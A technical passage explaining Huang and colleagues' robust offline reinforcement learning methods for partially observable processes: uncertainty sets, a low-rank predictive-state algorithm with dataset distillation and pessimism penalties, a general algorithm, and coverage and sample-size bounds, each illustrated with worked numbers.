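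The same radius limits nature very differently in the two sets. Suppose a machine never fails under $\theta^*$ in 20 steps, and $\xi=0.1$ in total variation. The next-observation set lets nature cause a failure with probability 0.1 at each step, so the machine's survival probability can be as low as $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. The sequence set guarantees a survival probability of at least 90%. But if a warning light appears in 5% of episodes, the sequence set lets nature change everything that follows the light, while the next-observation set allows a shift of at most 0.1 per step.

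### Learning the centre of the set

The learner does not know $\theta^*$, so it must be pessimistic about its estimate as well as about deployment. The main algorithm assumes that $\theta^*$ has low rank, so that a short vector of predictions $\psi$ summarises each history, as in the predictive state representations described earlier. It has four steps.

The learner first fits the model $\hat\theta$ with the highest likelihood. It then keeps only the episodes to which $\hat\theta$ gives at least a tiny probability $p_{\min}$, so that the fitted predictions are accurate on the remaining data. Huang and colleagues call this step dataset distillation. It removes very little data. With 5 observations, 2 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, $p_{\min}$ is about $5\times10^{-48}$ at 95% confidence, while a typical episode has a probability of around $10^{-20}$ if all episodes are equally likely.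 Huang and colleagues prove that a constant share of the log remains with high probability.

In the third step, the learner computes a penalty for each possible episode from the predictions $\hat\psi_h$ along it:

$$\hat b=\min\Big\{\alpha\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h\hat\psi_h^{\top}\hat U_h^{-1}\hat\psi_h}\,,\;1\Big\},\qquad \hat U_h=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{log}}\hat\psi_h\hat\psi_h^{\top}.$$

The penalty is small when the log contains many histories with similar predictions, even if none of them is identical. Finally, the learner chooses the policy with the highest value of

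$$V^{\pi}_{\text{worst case around }\hat\theta}\;-\;C\,\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\hat\theta}\big[\hat b\big].$$

This is a lower confidence bound on the policy's worst-case value around the true $\theta^*$. The constant $C$ depends on the type of set.

Huang and colleagues give a second algorithm that does not assume low rank. It keeps every model that fits the log nearly as well as the best one, computes the policy's worst-case value around each, and takes the lowest.

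### Coverage and sample size

The coverage condition for the low-rank algorithm compares the average of $\psi\psi^{\top}$ under the best robust policy with its average in the logged data, and takes the largest ratio over all directions. The condition for the general algorithm takes the ratio of each history's probability under the policy to its probability in the logged data, squares it, averages over the logged data, and sums over steps.

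In the earlier example with one state, two actions and a random operator, the prediction is the same after every history, so the first coefficient is 1. The second coefficient is about 2.1 million at 20 steps, because the log rarely contains a long run of the same action. Both coefficients concern only the best robust policy. Both conditions are weaker than the one in earlier work on offline PSRs, which limited the ratio for each individual history.

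If the coefficient is finite, the shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ logged episodes, so reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The factors in front of this rate are large: for rank 2 and the sizes above, the theory's value of $\alpha$ is about 3,000 even if every unspecified constant is 1 and the operator tried both actions equally often. With this $\alpha$, the penalty stays at its cap of 1, which is also the highest possible return, until the log has roughly four billion episodes. An analyst could use a much smaller $\alpha$, but the proof would no longer apply to the resulting bound.

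For next-observation sets, the constant $C$ also grows with the largest ratio by which any model in the set can raise the probability of a history. Huang and colleagues expect this ratio to be small for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the average logarithm of the ratio is at most $\xi$ per step. But a small average does not limit the maximum. If each step has an observation with probability 0.01, a radius of 0.1 lets nature raise that probability to 0.08. A history of 20 such observations then becomes $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, times as likely.

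The general algorithm does not assume low rank, but its bound grows with the size of the model class. A process with no structure has more than $10^{19}$ free probabilities at the sizes above, so the analyst still has to supply a much smaller class that contains the true process.

Huang and colleagues prove these results but report no experiment in the main text. They describe the low-rank algorithm as the more practical of the two, since known methods can solve each minimisation in the Bellman equation. For the sequence sets, their formula for the worst case has one term for each combination of observations and actions, about $5\times10^{19}$ terms for 20 steps, so using it on a problem of that length would require a way to avoid the sum.
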